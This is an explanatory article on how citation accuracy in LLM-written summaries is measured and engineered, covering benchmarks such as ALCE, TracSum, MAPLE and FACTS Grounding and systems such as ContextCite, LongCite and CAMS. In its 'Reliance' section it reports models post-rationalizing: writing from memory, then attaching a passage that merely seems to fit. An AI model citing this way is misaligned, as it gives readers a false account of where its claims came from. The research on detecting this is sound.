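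Let *s* be a sentence and *C* the set of passages it cites. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if a checker finds that the passages in *P*, read together, entail *s*, and 0 if not. *Citation recall* is a score for each sentence:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

*Citation precision* is a score for each citation. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it:

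*c* is irrelevant if φ({*c*}, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The summary's recall is the average of its sentences' recall scores, and its precision is the average of its citations' precision scores. For claim 2 of the drug trial, that 55% of those on the drug reported less pain, three possible sets of citations score as follows.

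| Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0 | 0 |
| S2, S3 | 1 | 1 |
| S2, S3, S6 | 1 | 2/3 |

S3 alone does not support the claim, because the number of patients on the drug is in S2. When the summary cites both, both are relevant, because removing either one would leave the claim unsupported. S6 gives the trial's funder, which cannot support the claim, and S2 and S3 support it without S6, so two of the three citations count as relevant.

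If only recall were measured, a system could get full recall for every claim the source supports by citing all six sentences each time. For claim 2, its precision would be 2/6. Researchers often combine the two scores into one, *citation F1*, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last row of the table has a citation F1 of 0.8.

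Gao and colleagues count two citations as precise if each passage fully supports the sentence, because people often cite more than one source for an important claim and readers may welcome it. However, their formula handles partial support poorly. Suppose a summary states that 120 patients got either the drug or a placebo, and cites S1 and S2. S2 is enough by itself, since sixty patients on the drug and sixty on the placebo make 120. S1 gives the total but not what the patients received, so it counts as irrelevant under the formula, although a reader might find it the quickest way to confirm the number.

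The flaw appeared when Gao and colleagues compared the software's verdicts with those of human raters. The two agreed on 85% of the recall verdicts but only 78% of the precision verdicts. The raters accepted about a third of the citations that the software had flagged as irrelevant.

An answer can also get high citation scores without being good. On one set of factual questions, Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. These answers scored 98.7% on both citation recall and precision but contained only 19% of the correct short answers, against 40% for ChatGPT. A summary could likewise score well by copying and citing two unimportant sentences from its source.

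A later benchmark, *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), scores each sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Recall scores all the cited documents together, while precision scores each document separately and averages the results. This method gives credit for partial support, but it can also mark down correct citations. S2 and S3 are exactly the right citations for claim 2, but each supports it only in part, so their precision would be 0.5.

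### Documents, sentences and phrases

A citation can be correct and still not be much use. If every claim in the drug-trial summary cited "the trial report", every supported claim would pass, but the reader still wouldn't know where in the report to find the evidence. This is a much bigger problem in a sixty-page report than in one of six sentences. This is why Gao and colleagues divided their sources into 100-word passages, while some commercial systems at the time cited entire web pages.

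The documents in *MAVIS* include images as well as text, and the models Song and colleagues tested made things up more often from images than from text. A reader who follows a citation to a diagram also has no sentence to compare with the claim.

In *TracSum* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025), summaries cite individual sentences from their source. The dataset covers 500 abstracts of clinical trials on melanoma, a skin cancer, and seven aspects that a doctor might ask about: aims, intervention, outcomes, participants, medicine, duration and side effects. For each abstract and aspect, a system has to write a short summary and list the sentences it is based on. If the abstract contains nothing on the aspect, the correct output is "Unknown" with no citations. This was the case for 638 of the 3,500 pairs of summaries and citations.

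A language model, Mistral Large, drafted all the pairs. Two people, one with medical and one with computing training, rated each draft, and the annotators then revised the 741 pairs (21%) with low or conflicting ratings. The finished pairs serve as references. They allow TracSum to score a system in four ways:

- *Claim recall* is the share of the reference summary's claims that the system's summary entails.
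- *Claim precision* is the share of the system's claims that the reference summary entails.
- *Citation recall* is the number of valid citations divided by the number in the reference.
- *Citation precision* is the number of valid citations divided by the number the system gave.

A citation is valid if it also appears in the reference and the cited sentence by itself supports the system's summary. ALCE, by contrast, has no reference citations and evaluates the cited passages together.

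Among general-purpose models, citation F1 ranged from 53% for Mistral-7B to 72% for Llama-3.1-70B, with GPT-4o at 70%. A small model that Chu and colleagues trained on the benchmark's examples reached 77%. Results differed much more between aspects than between models. One version of the trained system scored 93% on duration but 50% on outcomes, which are usually what a doctor most wants to know. Duration was easy partly because 69% of its test cases had nothing to report, whereas outcomes tend to be spread over many sentences.

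The scores also depend on the checker. One annotator scored the system's output for ten abstracts by hand. Those scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the scores from the checker that Gao and colleagues had used, and 0.80 with the scores from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was better at handling abbreviations, such as "RT group" for patients who got radiation therapy.

Sentences in medical abstracts can be long, so a reader who follows a citation to one may still have to search it for the dose or percentage. In the *MAPLE* benchmark, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) therefore ask systems to cite phrases as well as sentences. The benchmark has 152 abstracts of melanoma trials, 16 aspects and 1,799 summaries written by people. The average abstract has about 14 sentences, and the average summary draws on 1.4 of them and on 3.4 phrases within them.

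Each phrase must be an unbroken string of words copied from a cited sentence, so software can confirm it with a text search. For claim 2, the phrases could be "Sixty got a new drug" from S2 and "33 patients on the drug" from S3. The existence test is more useful for phrases than for sentence numbers. A model can introduce errors when it explains its evidence in its own words, but a copied phrase is either in the source or not. The summary must also repeat or paraphrase the phrase, so that a system can't score well by highlighting unrelated text.

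MAPLE also gives full marks to a system that returns nothing when the abstract lacks the requested information. If an abstract names no funder, for example, a system that invents one gets no marks for precision. This matters because a model that always produces an answer will guess when the abstract doesn't contain one. However, the published results appear to cover only the 1,799 cases in which the abstract did contain the requested information, so they show little about how well the models handle missing information.

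Chu and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Citation F1 ranged from 86% to 91% for sentences and from 66% to 85% for phrases. All eleven had higher precision than recall on phrases, meaning they mostly highlighted too little. GPT-5.2, for example, had 84% precision and 63% recall. Even the best model, GLM-5.1, missed about a fifth of the phrases the annotator had marked.

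Citing phrases leaves less to read than citing whole sentences. Depending on the model, the valid phrases contained 53% to 71% fewer words than the sentences they came from. A system could also raise that figure by leaving out evidence, so it is meaningful only alongside recall. Chu and colleagues counted words and did not time any clinicians.

The later benchmark tests newer models but also scores them more leniently, so the rise from about 70% to about 90% doesn't show that models became much better at citing sentences. In MAPLE, a cited sentence counts towards recall if the annotator cited it too, and towards precision if it supports any claim in the summary, even if the annotator left it out. The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of model, as claim 2 shows. Suppose the summary contains only that claim and cites S2, S3 and S6, the reference cites S2 and S3, and the checker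 makes no mistakes.

| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 1 | 2/3 |
| MAVIS | 1 | 1/3 |
| TracSum | 0 | 0 |
| MAPLE | 1 | 0 |

The zeros arise because TracSum and MAPLE show the checker one cited sentence at a time, and no single sentence supports the figure of 55%. This is rarely a problem when a summary stays close to one sentence of an abstract, but when a summary combines information from several sentences or calculates a figure from them, good citations are marked as failures.

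### Reliance

Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for cases like the Berlin example, where a model writes from memory and then attaches a passage that seems to fit. ALCE includes a deliberate test of this, in which ChatGPT answered without seeing any passages and separate software then attached the best match to each sentence. On one set of factual questions, the answers were almost as accurate as when ChatGPT had the passages (38% against 40%), but citation recall fell from 74% to 27%. Support scores can therefore be used to detect clumsy post-rationalization, but not to distinguish the 27% that happened to fit from citations that a model actually used.

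For Wallat and colleagues, a citation that links statement *s* to document *a* is faithful if three conditions hold:

1. *a* is among the documents that the model retrieved.
2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The causal condition is the new one, and nobody can observe it directly. Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences from it. If someone alters the relevant information in *a*, the model should change its statement or get its evidence elsewhere. If someone adds irrelevant material to the other documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

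They tested the second consequence on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to answer with citations. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited statement from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the same question again. Those two words are not evidence without their context, so a model that relies on a passage's meaning should ignore them.

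When the old statement reappeared, the model cited the passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from outside the question's search results. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a control. A doctored passage might attract a citation for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they also ran the model without those words and subtracted:

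attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

For a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the subtracted term, which is the citation rate without the planted words, is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original input, and the same software then gives the same answer. For a passage from an unrelated question, the measured rate was 0.2%. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the model cites it 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them, so the planted words do not explain the high rate. A fairer count includes only citations attached to the sentence the words came from.

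Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Command R+. In one case it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still in the input.

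Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, in this case mainly correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rate for relevant passages that the model had not originally cited.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
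| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the base model's result on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three question sets, but the rate across all three is 13%, or about one in eight. Training for correct answers did not help. R-Search had a higher rate of unfaithful citations on web pages, and this was the only difference from the base model that was unlikely to be chance. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own.

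These rates probably don't measure the share of citations that models write from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model could be citing it because it was told to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often that explanation fits. The plot summary also doesn't support the claim about Ledger, so a strict checker would have rejected the new citation without knowing whether the model relied on the passage. The experiment does show that a few matching words can determine where a citation goes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced which internal components of Llama-3.1-8B produce citations and similarly found that the model relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in both the claim and the passage.

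*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test, based on the first of Wallat and colleagues' two consequences. The researchers pick a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and run the model again. For example, if every mention of Berlin became Hamburg, a model that relied on the passages would answer that Germany's capital is Hamburg. If it still answered Berlin, it would be using its memory. The researchers discard cases where the model gives both values or neither. They also exclude values that appear in the question, since the model could get them from there.

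In this test, a model might read the passage but fall back on memory because the passage contradicts something well known. It would then count as relying on memory even if its summary of the original passage had been based on that passage. The result is therefore easier to interpret for obscure facts than for famous ones.

### Removing passages

Changing a passage shows whether the model's output changes with it. Another test is to remove passages and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned removal into a general method that scores every sentence of the source.

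The obvious way is to remove one sentence at a time, but that takes a separate run for every sentence of the source. It can also miss a fact that the source states twice, because either copy is enough. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences instead. Let *v* be a list with a 1 for each sentence that stays and a 0 for each that goes, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability that the model writes the original statement from what is left. The method has four steps:

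1. Choose a number of random lists *v*, often as few as 32.
2. Run the model on each reduced source and record *f*(*v*).
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), and fit the formula *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … to the results, using a technique that sets most of the weights to zero.
4. Use the weight *w*ᵢ as the score of sentence *i*.

The method uses log-odds because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. Suppose the model writes claim 2 with a probability of 0.8 when S3 is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The log-odds are 1.39 and −2.20, so S3 would get a weight of about 3.6, the difference between them. S6 would get a weight near zero. Setting most weights to zero makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, two of the source's 98 sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect.

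A formula that adds up separate effects is only an approximation. For example, Claim 2 needs both S2 and S3, so removing either ruins the calculation, and removing the other as well does little further harm. Still, the formula predicted the effects of random removals well across three collections. In one of them, models summarized CNN and Daily Mail stories. Removing the sentences with the highest scores also reduced the statement's probability at least as much as removing the sentences other methods picked. One of those methods chose the sentences closest in meaning to the statement, which is roughly what post-rationalization does.

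Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which finds the passages that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which finds those that support it. The difference is most useful when a claim is wrong. For the drug-trial summary, a search for support would find nothing for either vomiting or ibuprofen. ContextCite would probably point to S5 for vomiting, showing what the model misread, and to little for ibuprofen, suggesting that the model added it from memory. ContextCite could therefore help separate contradicted details from added ones.

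The scores can also help a model check its own answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its answers were correct when they gave it only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole text.

ContextCite requires the probability that the model assigns to a given piece of text, which not every provider makes available, and dozens of extra runs for each response. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation that similar methods need by first using a smaller model to discard unpromising passages, but this loses some accuracy. For now these are tools for people who study or build such systems, and a reader with only the finished summary cannot use them.

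### Does reliance matter to a reader?

A reader can check whether 55% of the patients on the drug reported less pain by opening S2 and S3 and doing the division. How the model arrived at the figure doesn't affect whether the source supports it. People often write this way too. A doctor may write down a fact from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and most readers would not object if the reference supports it. The test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed does not consider the writer's process.

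Wallat and colleagues reply that support can be hard to judge in complex documents, such as legal and medical ones. A reader who can't easily tell whether a passage supports a claim may accept the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document, and that trust is misplaced if it didn't. This argument is good when applied to specialist documents but weaker when applied to a six-sentence report.

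A stronger reason, I would say, concerns the citations that nobody opens.

 

Someone who checks five of a summary's fifty citations is using them to judge the other forty-five, which works only if the model treats familiar and unfamiliar material alike. A model that writes from memory will be right where the source agrees with common knowledge and is likely to be wrong where the source departs from it, as when a new trial contradicts older ones or a contract contains an unusual clause. People often need a summary most in such cases, and a spot check of familiar facts would not reveal these errors.

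What a model relies on can also affect what its summary leaves out. A model that starts by assuming the drug works can find real support for this in S3 and never mention the caveat in S4 that the difference may be due to chance. Every citation in such a summary could still pass a check of whether the cited sentence supports the claim.

When a reader has opened and understood a citation, it is enough that the source supports the claim. Evidence that the model relied on the source is useful for citations the reader hasn't opened and for choosing between systems. This evidence matters less when the source is private or new, such as a patient's record or yesterday's meeting, because the model can't have memorized the contents, although it can still guess. Anyone choosing a system for well-known material can try a small version of the editing test by changing a few familiar facts in a sample document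 and checking whether the summary changes too.

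## How is a model made to tie its summary to the source?

In free-form generation, someone gives the model a document and asks for a summary that uses only the text. That instruction is the only thing that ties the summary to its source. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among the tokens that are likely given the document, the instruction and the summary so far. Those likelihoods also depend on everything the model learned in training, and no step compares the finished sentence with the document.

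A model can add unsupported details wherever it has to choose its own words. In the drug-trial summary, "vomiting" is a likely word after "left because of", since reports of side effects often mention it alongside nausea. A sentence linking the drug to the pain relief needs a connecting phrase, and "thanks to" is a common one. A model that has run out of source material can also add background, such as the remark about ibuprofen.

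Telling a model not to add or change facts makes it less likely to do so but doesn't rule it out. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, a report on experiments from 2023, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite sentences copied from documents. The prompt told it not to "deviate from the facts of these sentences or add any new information". One document described a break-in to a computer network as "likely", and the rewritten version changed this to "highly likely". Another rewrite described a woman who had been married to an alleged gunman for almost ten years as having known him for that long.

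Developers can tie a summary to its source in four main ways. The system can cite passages as it writes, select passages before it writes, look for supporting passages afterward, or check a finished draft and correct it. Some systems combine several of these methods.

### Citing while writing

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) puts a number before every sentence of the source. The model receives the numbered text with one worked example, and must end each statement with the numbers of the sentences that support it. For the drug trial, it might write "55% of those on the drug reported less pain [2-3]", and software would then show the reader sentences 2 and 3. The model produces the text and numbers in a single pass, which is efficient but leaves no intermediate output to inspect. *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that the method depends entirely on how precisely the model follows the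 format.

The model predicts citation numbers the same way it predicts any other tokens, so they can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues tested this on several tasks, including 200 summaries of government reports. GPT-4o judged the citations and rated how correct each summary was, both when the model was required to cite and when it wasn't. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Citation F1 | Correctness when citing | Correctness without citing |
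|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 46.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 49.6 | 62.1 |
| LongCite-8B | 78.5 | 63.0 | 54.4 |

The small Llama model often broke the format or found no evidence. GPT-4o cited fairly well, but its summaries got worse when it had to cite.

Zhang and colleagues trained LongCite-8B, a Llama model of the same size, to cite. They built its 44,600 training examples in the opposite order, answer first and citations second. A large model wrote a question and an answer from a long text, software used the answer to find relevant chunks, and the large model then picked out the supporting sentences in them. Training greatly raised citation F1. It also raised correctness from 54.4 to 63.0, but the ordinary Llama model already scored 62.1 when it didn't have to cite anything. Training therefore seems to have removed the drop in correctness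 that citing caused, without making the summaries much better.

Single sentences may also be the wrong unit for a model to cite. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four models the English part of the same benchmark and varied the size of the numbered unit from one sentence to 32. Larger units lead to more cited text, so they compared only statements that cited similar amounts. Among Llama-3.3-70B's statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, citation F1 was 0.37 when each unit was a single sentence and 0.67 when each was eight sentences. Units of four or eight sentences did best in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the correctness of the answers hardly changed.

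Wang and colleagues suspect that numbering each sentence cuts a statement off from its context. In their example, one sentence names Alberic III and later ones give the family relationship the question asked about. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name. Part of the gain from using larger units may come from the scoring, since a unit of eight sentences counts as relevant if any part of it is. Larger units also give the reader more to read.

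Commercial products now do the numbering for the developer. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers using its Claude models, splits documents into sentences and lets the model cite one or more consecutive sentences. The software returns each cited piece of the answer with the quoted text and its position. In Anthropic's sample output, the answer "blue" comes with the sentence "The sky is blue." and its position in the document, from character 20 to character 36. Citations always point to a place in the documents the developer supplied, but the text there may not support the claim, and some claims may have no citation. When an answer is a list of fields, the documentation tells developers to check that every field has at least one citation, because the software doesn't guarantee it.

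### Selecting first and writing afterwards

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, choose the passages before any of the wording exists. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies out the stretches of the source, or *spans*, that belong in the summary. Software searches the source for each span and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each future sentence, and puts the groups in order.
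3. The model writes a sentence for each group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text reads smoothly.

From the trial report, the model might select the spans "Sixty got a new drug", "33 patients on the drug", "reported less pain" and "the difference may be due to chance" as one group. It could then write "Of sixty patients on the drug, 33 reported less pain, though this may be due to chance", with the group already serving as the sentence's citation.

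Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini on sets of news articles, and compared it with the same model citing whole articles as it wrote. Human raters saw a version that combined the second and third steps. It cited about 75 tokens per sentence instead of 844, and checking took 22 seconds instead of 47. The raters found full support for only 80% of its sentences, against 89% for the other system, though a whole article will naturally support more than a few words from it.

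Of 109 sentences that the raters rejected, about 42% had partial support. The details missing from the selected spans were often in the same sentence as the span or a neighbouring one, so a reader who opened the document at the span would probably find them. In the third step, the model's input still includes the text around the marked spans, so the model can pick up a name or date from the same sentence.

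In the system that wrote "highly likely", a program called occams copies whole sentences from the source up to a length limit, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites them as a paragraph without access to the rest of the source. The rewriting doesn't record which copied sentences each new sentence came from, so software proposes the three that are closest in meaning. Analysts then judge whether the proposed sentences support the new one and whether any of them contradicts it.

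On news articles, B and colleagues report contradictions in 5.6% of the analysts' judgements, compared with 13.3% when GPT-3.5 summarized the full articles. On posts and news items about disasters, the rate was 8.9% for both. I would not put much weight on these figures because each comes from three people judging 30 sentences, and in one group a single annotator marked 14 of the 17 contradictions. The news extracts were also only about five sentences long, so three proposals covered most of the text.

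Rewriting a summary can make it harder to tell which sources support each sentence. Lajewska and Balog, in *The University of Stavanger (IAI) at the TREC 2024 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track*, describe a question-answering system that selects facts, groups them and writes one sentence per group, each with its own list of sources. If a model then rewrites the whole answer for fluency, every sentence ends up with the same combined list.

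### Claims with the source attached

The same fact may appear in three articles in three different wordings, and a method that works with spans has no record that they belong together. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, therefore works with claims. The system, CAMS, has five stages:

1. **Extract.** A model (Claude Opus 4.8 in the tests) lists the claims in each document. It writes each claim so that it makes sense alone, and copies the exact words that support it. Software then finds the position of the quotation, because models are bad at counting positions.
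2. **Group.** Software puts claims with similar meanings together, but only if an entailment model finds that they entail each other. "30 killed" and "47 killed" look similar to software that compares meanings, and this test keeps them apart. Each group keeps the positions of all its quotations. CAMS also records which groups contradict each other.
3. **Select.** A small trained model scores each group for importance and for how well its quotations support it. Software then picks groups one by one.
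4. **Write.** The language model sees only the selected claims, each with a label, and must end every sentence with the labels it used.
5. **Verify.** A checker tests whether the cited passages support the sentence as a whole and each fact in it. If they don't, CAMS looks for a better citation or rewrites the sentence, at most twice, and then deletes it.

One set of articles in the paper covers the recall of a medicine. Three of them report in different words that the US drug regulator had put the recall in its most serious class, and CAMS combined these reports into one claim with three sources. The company blamed an outside supplier for the impurity, while investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS recorded this contradiction, but the same language model mentioned only the supplier when it summarized the articles without CAMS.

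Every sentence that CAMS produces can be traced to at least one real passage, because CAMS discards any claim whose quotation it can't locate and any sentence without a valid label. Guan distinguishes this guarantee from faithfulness, which CAMS makes more likely but can't guarantee. In samples checked by people or models, 3% of quotations had no match and 4% matched the wrong occurrence of the same words. About 10% of the extracted claims went beyond their quotations, and filtering reduced this to 6%. In 12% of the claims, the model filled in a wrong name, time or place when it made the claim stand alone.

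The selection stage also has a setting that trades coverage for faithfulness. Let *s*(*g*) be the trained model's score for group *g*, and let *S* be the groups already chosen. CAMS computes

score(*g*) = *s*(*g*) − 0.5 × (similarity of *g* to the most similar group in *S*)

and keeps adding the best group until no score reaches a threshold θ, normally 0.6. A group with *s* = 0.9 that closely resembles a chosen one (similarity 0.8) scores 0.5 and stays out. With a similarity of 0.2 it would score 0.8 and get in. A higher θ admits fewer groups, mostly important and well-supported ones, so the summary becomes more faithful and covers less.

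Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First and with the same language model citing passages as it wrote. The main test used 5,622 sets of news articles from the MultiNews collection. Other tests used DiverseSumm, which has 245 stories on which the articles differ, and WCEP, which has about 1,000 events with very short summaries.

| Measure | Citing while writing | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
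| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Time for a person to check a claim | 31 s | 14 s | 9 s |
| Citation precision, separate checker | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Citation precision, related checker | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| Citation recall, separate checker | 70% | 78% | 81% |
| AlignScore, MultiNews | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| AlignScore, WCEP | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Conflicts between articles reported, DiverseSumm | 18% | 22% | 61% |
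| Coverage score, MultiNews | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Time to produce a summary | 10 s | 28 s | 75 s |

CAMS deletes sentences that its own checker rejects, so scoring the remaining sentences with a closely related checker would give it some unfair advantage. Guan therefore scored the systems with a separate checker that CAMS had not used at any stage, including the choice of thresholds. With that checker, CAMS's lead over Attribute First in citation precision shrank from ten points to eight. The checkers were trained on overlapping collections of examples, so they may make some of the same mistakes, but three people who didn't know which system had written what ranked the systems in the same order.

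CAMS did best where several articles support one statement. On 450 such statements, it found 64% of the supporting documents with 75% precision, while Attribute First found 38% with 61% precision. When Guan switched off the grouping, CAMS found only 31% of the supporting documents. Adding a second document to every citation, whether or not it supported the statement, found 57% but lowered precision to 55%.

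Most of the gain in checking time (a drop from 31 to 14 seconds) came from citing spans instead of passages, which Attribute First also does. The annotators saw only the claim and the cited text, so the times don't include any searching in the full article.

At its normal setting, CAMS covers less than the plain model and costs about eight times as much. Coverage matters when comparing faithfulness, because any system can be faithful if it reports only the few facts that every article repeats. When Guan varied θ for CAMS and the output length or number of spans for the other two systems, CAMS was more faithful at every level of coverage that all three reached. Its AlignScore lead over Attribute First was about 0.10 at a coverage of 0.68 and 0.07 below 0.5. Neither of the other systems went above 0.68, so these tests don't show how CAMS compares when a summary has to be thorough. All the tests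 used English news, which Claude may well have seen in training.

### Writing first and attaching sources afterwards

A system can also let the model write the summary first and look for sources afterward. It takes each sentence of the draft, searches the source for the passages that match it best, and attaches those that a checker accepts. This works on any text, including one that a person wrote, and the model doesn't have to cite sources as it writes. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) reports that 18% of the methods that draw on outside documents work this way, mostly for answering questions.

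The search can find a passage that fits a sentence but that the model did not use to write it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. It can also find a passage that only resembles the sentence. When B and colleagues had software link human-written news summaries to their sources, analysts marked a contradiction in up to 10% of their judgements. In most of these cases, though, the linked sentence lacked some of the summary's information or was only loosely related to it. A few links led to articles about a different stage of the same story, when the facts were different.

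Guan tested how much the order matters by changing only that. One version of CAMS wrote from the same selected claims but without labels, and software added the citations afterwards. Citation precision fell from 84% in the normal version to 79%. Completeness fell more, with 11% of sentences getting no citation. The sentences with citations had 1.3 spans per claim instead of 1.8, because the search tended to return only the best match and miss the other articles.

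Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, instead recommend attaching sources after writing in most high-stakes work. On the ALCE questions, their best system that did this found 75% of the correct citations, against 37% for the best system that cited while writing. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, the figures were 74% and 27%, although citing while writing was more accurate there (a score of 94% against 75%).

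Guan's comparison is more informative for a summary of known documents. Most of Saxena and colleagues' tasks involved finding the right source in a large collection, with a small Llama model, and the systems they compared differed in much more than the order of the steps. Saxena and colleagues also found that giving the model retrieved documents mattered more than the order. On FEVER, providing them raised the accuracy of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

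### Checking the draft and changing it

The fourth design takes a finished draft, checks it claim by claim, and acts on the verdicts. The software can replace a bad citation, ask the model to rewrite the sentence, or delete it. LongSumEval's revision loop works along these lines, though it also tries to fill gaps. For the drug-trial summary, a perfect checker would reject three claims, and the result might be:

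> The clinic enrolled 120 patients. Fifty-five percent of those who took the drug reported less pain. Two patients on the drug left because of nausea.

The source now supports every claim, but the summary still doesn't mention the placebo group or the possibility that the difference was due to chance. Checking only the claims in the draft can't reveal such omissions, and deleting text can't fix them.

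Guan measured this cost by applying CAMS's final stage to drafts from the other systems.

| Draft | Citation precision | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | 59% → 64% | 0.66 → 0.49 |
| Attribute First | 76% → 77% | 0.58 → 0.53 |
| CAMS without its final stage | 77% → 84% | 0.62 → 0.60 |

Before the final check, CAMS's citations were barely more precise than Attribute First's, so most of its lead in precision comes from that check. The same check did little for the other drafts except shorten them. Guan's explanation is that a failed citation in CAMS can usually be repaired, because the right claim is often in the pool with its passages attached. A claim in a free-form draft may have no supporting passage, so it can only be rewritten or deleted.

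### Long sources summarized in pieces

When a source is too long for the model to read at once, the usual solution is to cut it into chunks, summarize each chunk, join neighbouring summaries, summarize those, and repeat until one summary is left. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that this can amplify errors, because each round after the first summarizes the previous round's text instead of the source.

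Pointers to an intermediate summary have the same problem, because they can only be used to check whether the summaries were merged accurately. Suppose the drug trial is one chapter of a long report, and the summary of that chapter changes nausea to vomiting. The model that writes the final summary repeats the mistake and cites the chapter summary. A checker that compares the two will accept the claim, because the chapter summary does mention vomiting. To find the error, the checker would have to compare the claim with the original chapter.

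One of the systems that Ou and Lapata tested works this way. It strips the citations from each intermediate summary and gives the summaries new labels for the next round, so the final citations lead to other summaries. A developer could keep the old citations and follow them back one level at a time, but errors would accumulate. If 90% of citations were right at each of three levels, and the errors were independent, only 73% of the final ones would lead to the right place (0.9³ = 0.729). There would also be more citations to follow at each step, because a sentence that merges four others inherits all their citations.

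Ou and Lapata give the model sentences from the original text along with the summaries it is merging. In their best version, a program picks important sentences from each chunk, and in later rounds it picks from those already chosen. They checked the claims in the final summaries of one novel against the book. With the extra sentences, 73% were correct, compared with 59% for ordinary merging and 49% when the copied sentences replaced the summaries altogether. Ou and Lapata suggest that stringing extracts together confused the model, and they also noticed that summaries made only from extracts focused on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. One book is very little evidence, but annotating a book can cost over $200.

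The copied sentences help the model but don't give the reader a citation for each claim. CAMS does, because it records each quotation's position in the source before merging any claims. It cuts long documents into overlapping chunks, finds each quotation within its chunk, and converts that position into one in the whole document. A quotation that starts 120 characters into a chunk that starts at character 8,000 gets the position 8,120. The claims already have their positions attached when CAMS merges them, so no position has to pass through a summary.

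## How often do current models add unsupported details, and does length matter?

Published failure rates range from about 3% to about 70%, and much of that variation comes from what each study counts. Some studies count unsupported claims, while others count whole responses containing any. Some also count vague responses as failures. The sources vary too, from short news items to reports of more than 20,000 words. Two prominent rankings disagree about which models do best. One is from Google, and the other is from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported text.

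Most of the scores below are for 2025 models, which now have successors. The scores show what makes errors more or less likely, but they are not error rates for late-2026 models.

### FACTS Grounding

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Google's test in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, and it has 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). Each consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. People wrote the requests, which all call for long summaries, rewrites or answers to questions. The writers had to avoid requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creativity, so the test mainly measures whether a model keeps to the text.

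The scoring works as follows:

1. Two LLM judges read the whole response. Each accepts it only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim fails the response.
2. The judges also decide whether the response properly addresses the request. A response that is too vague fails even if every claim in it has support.
3. The score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges.

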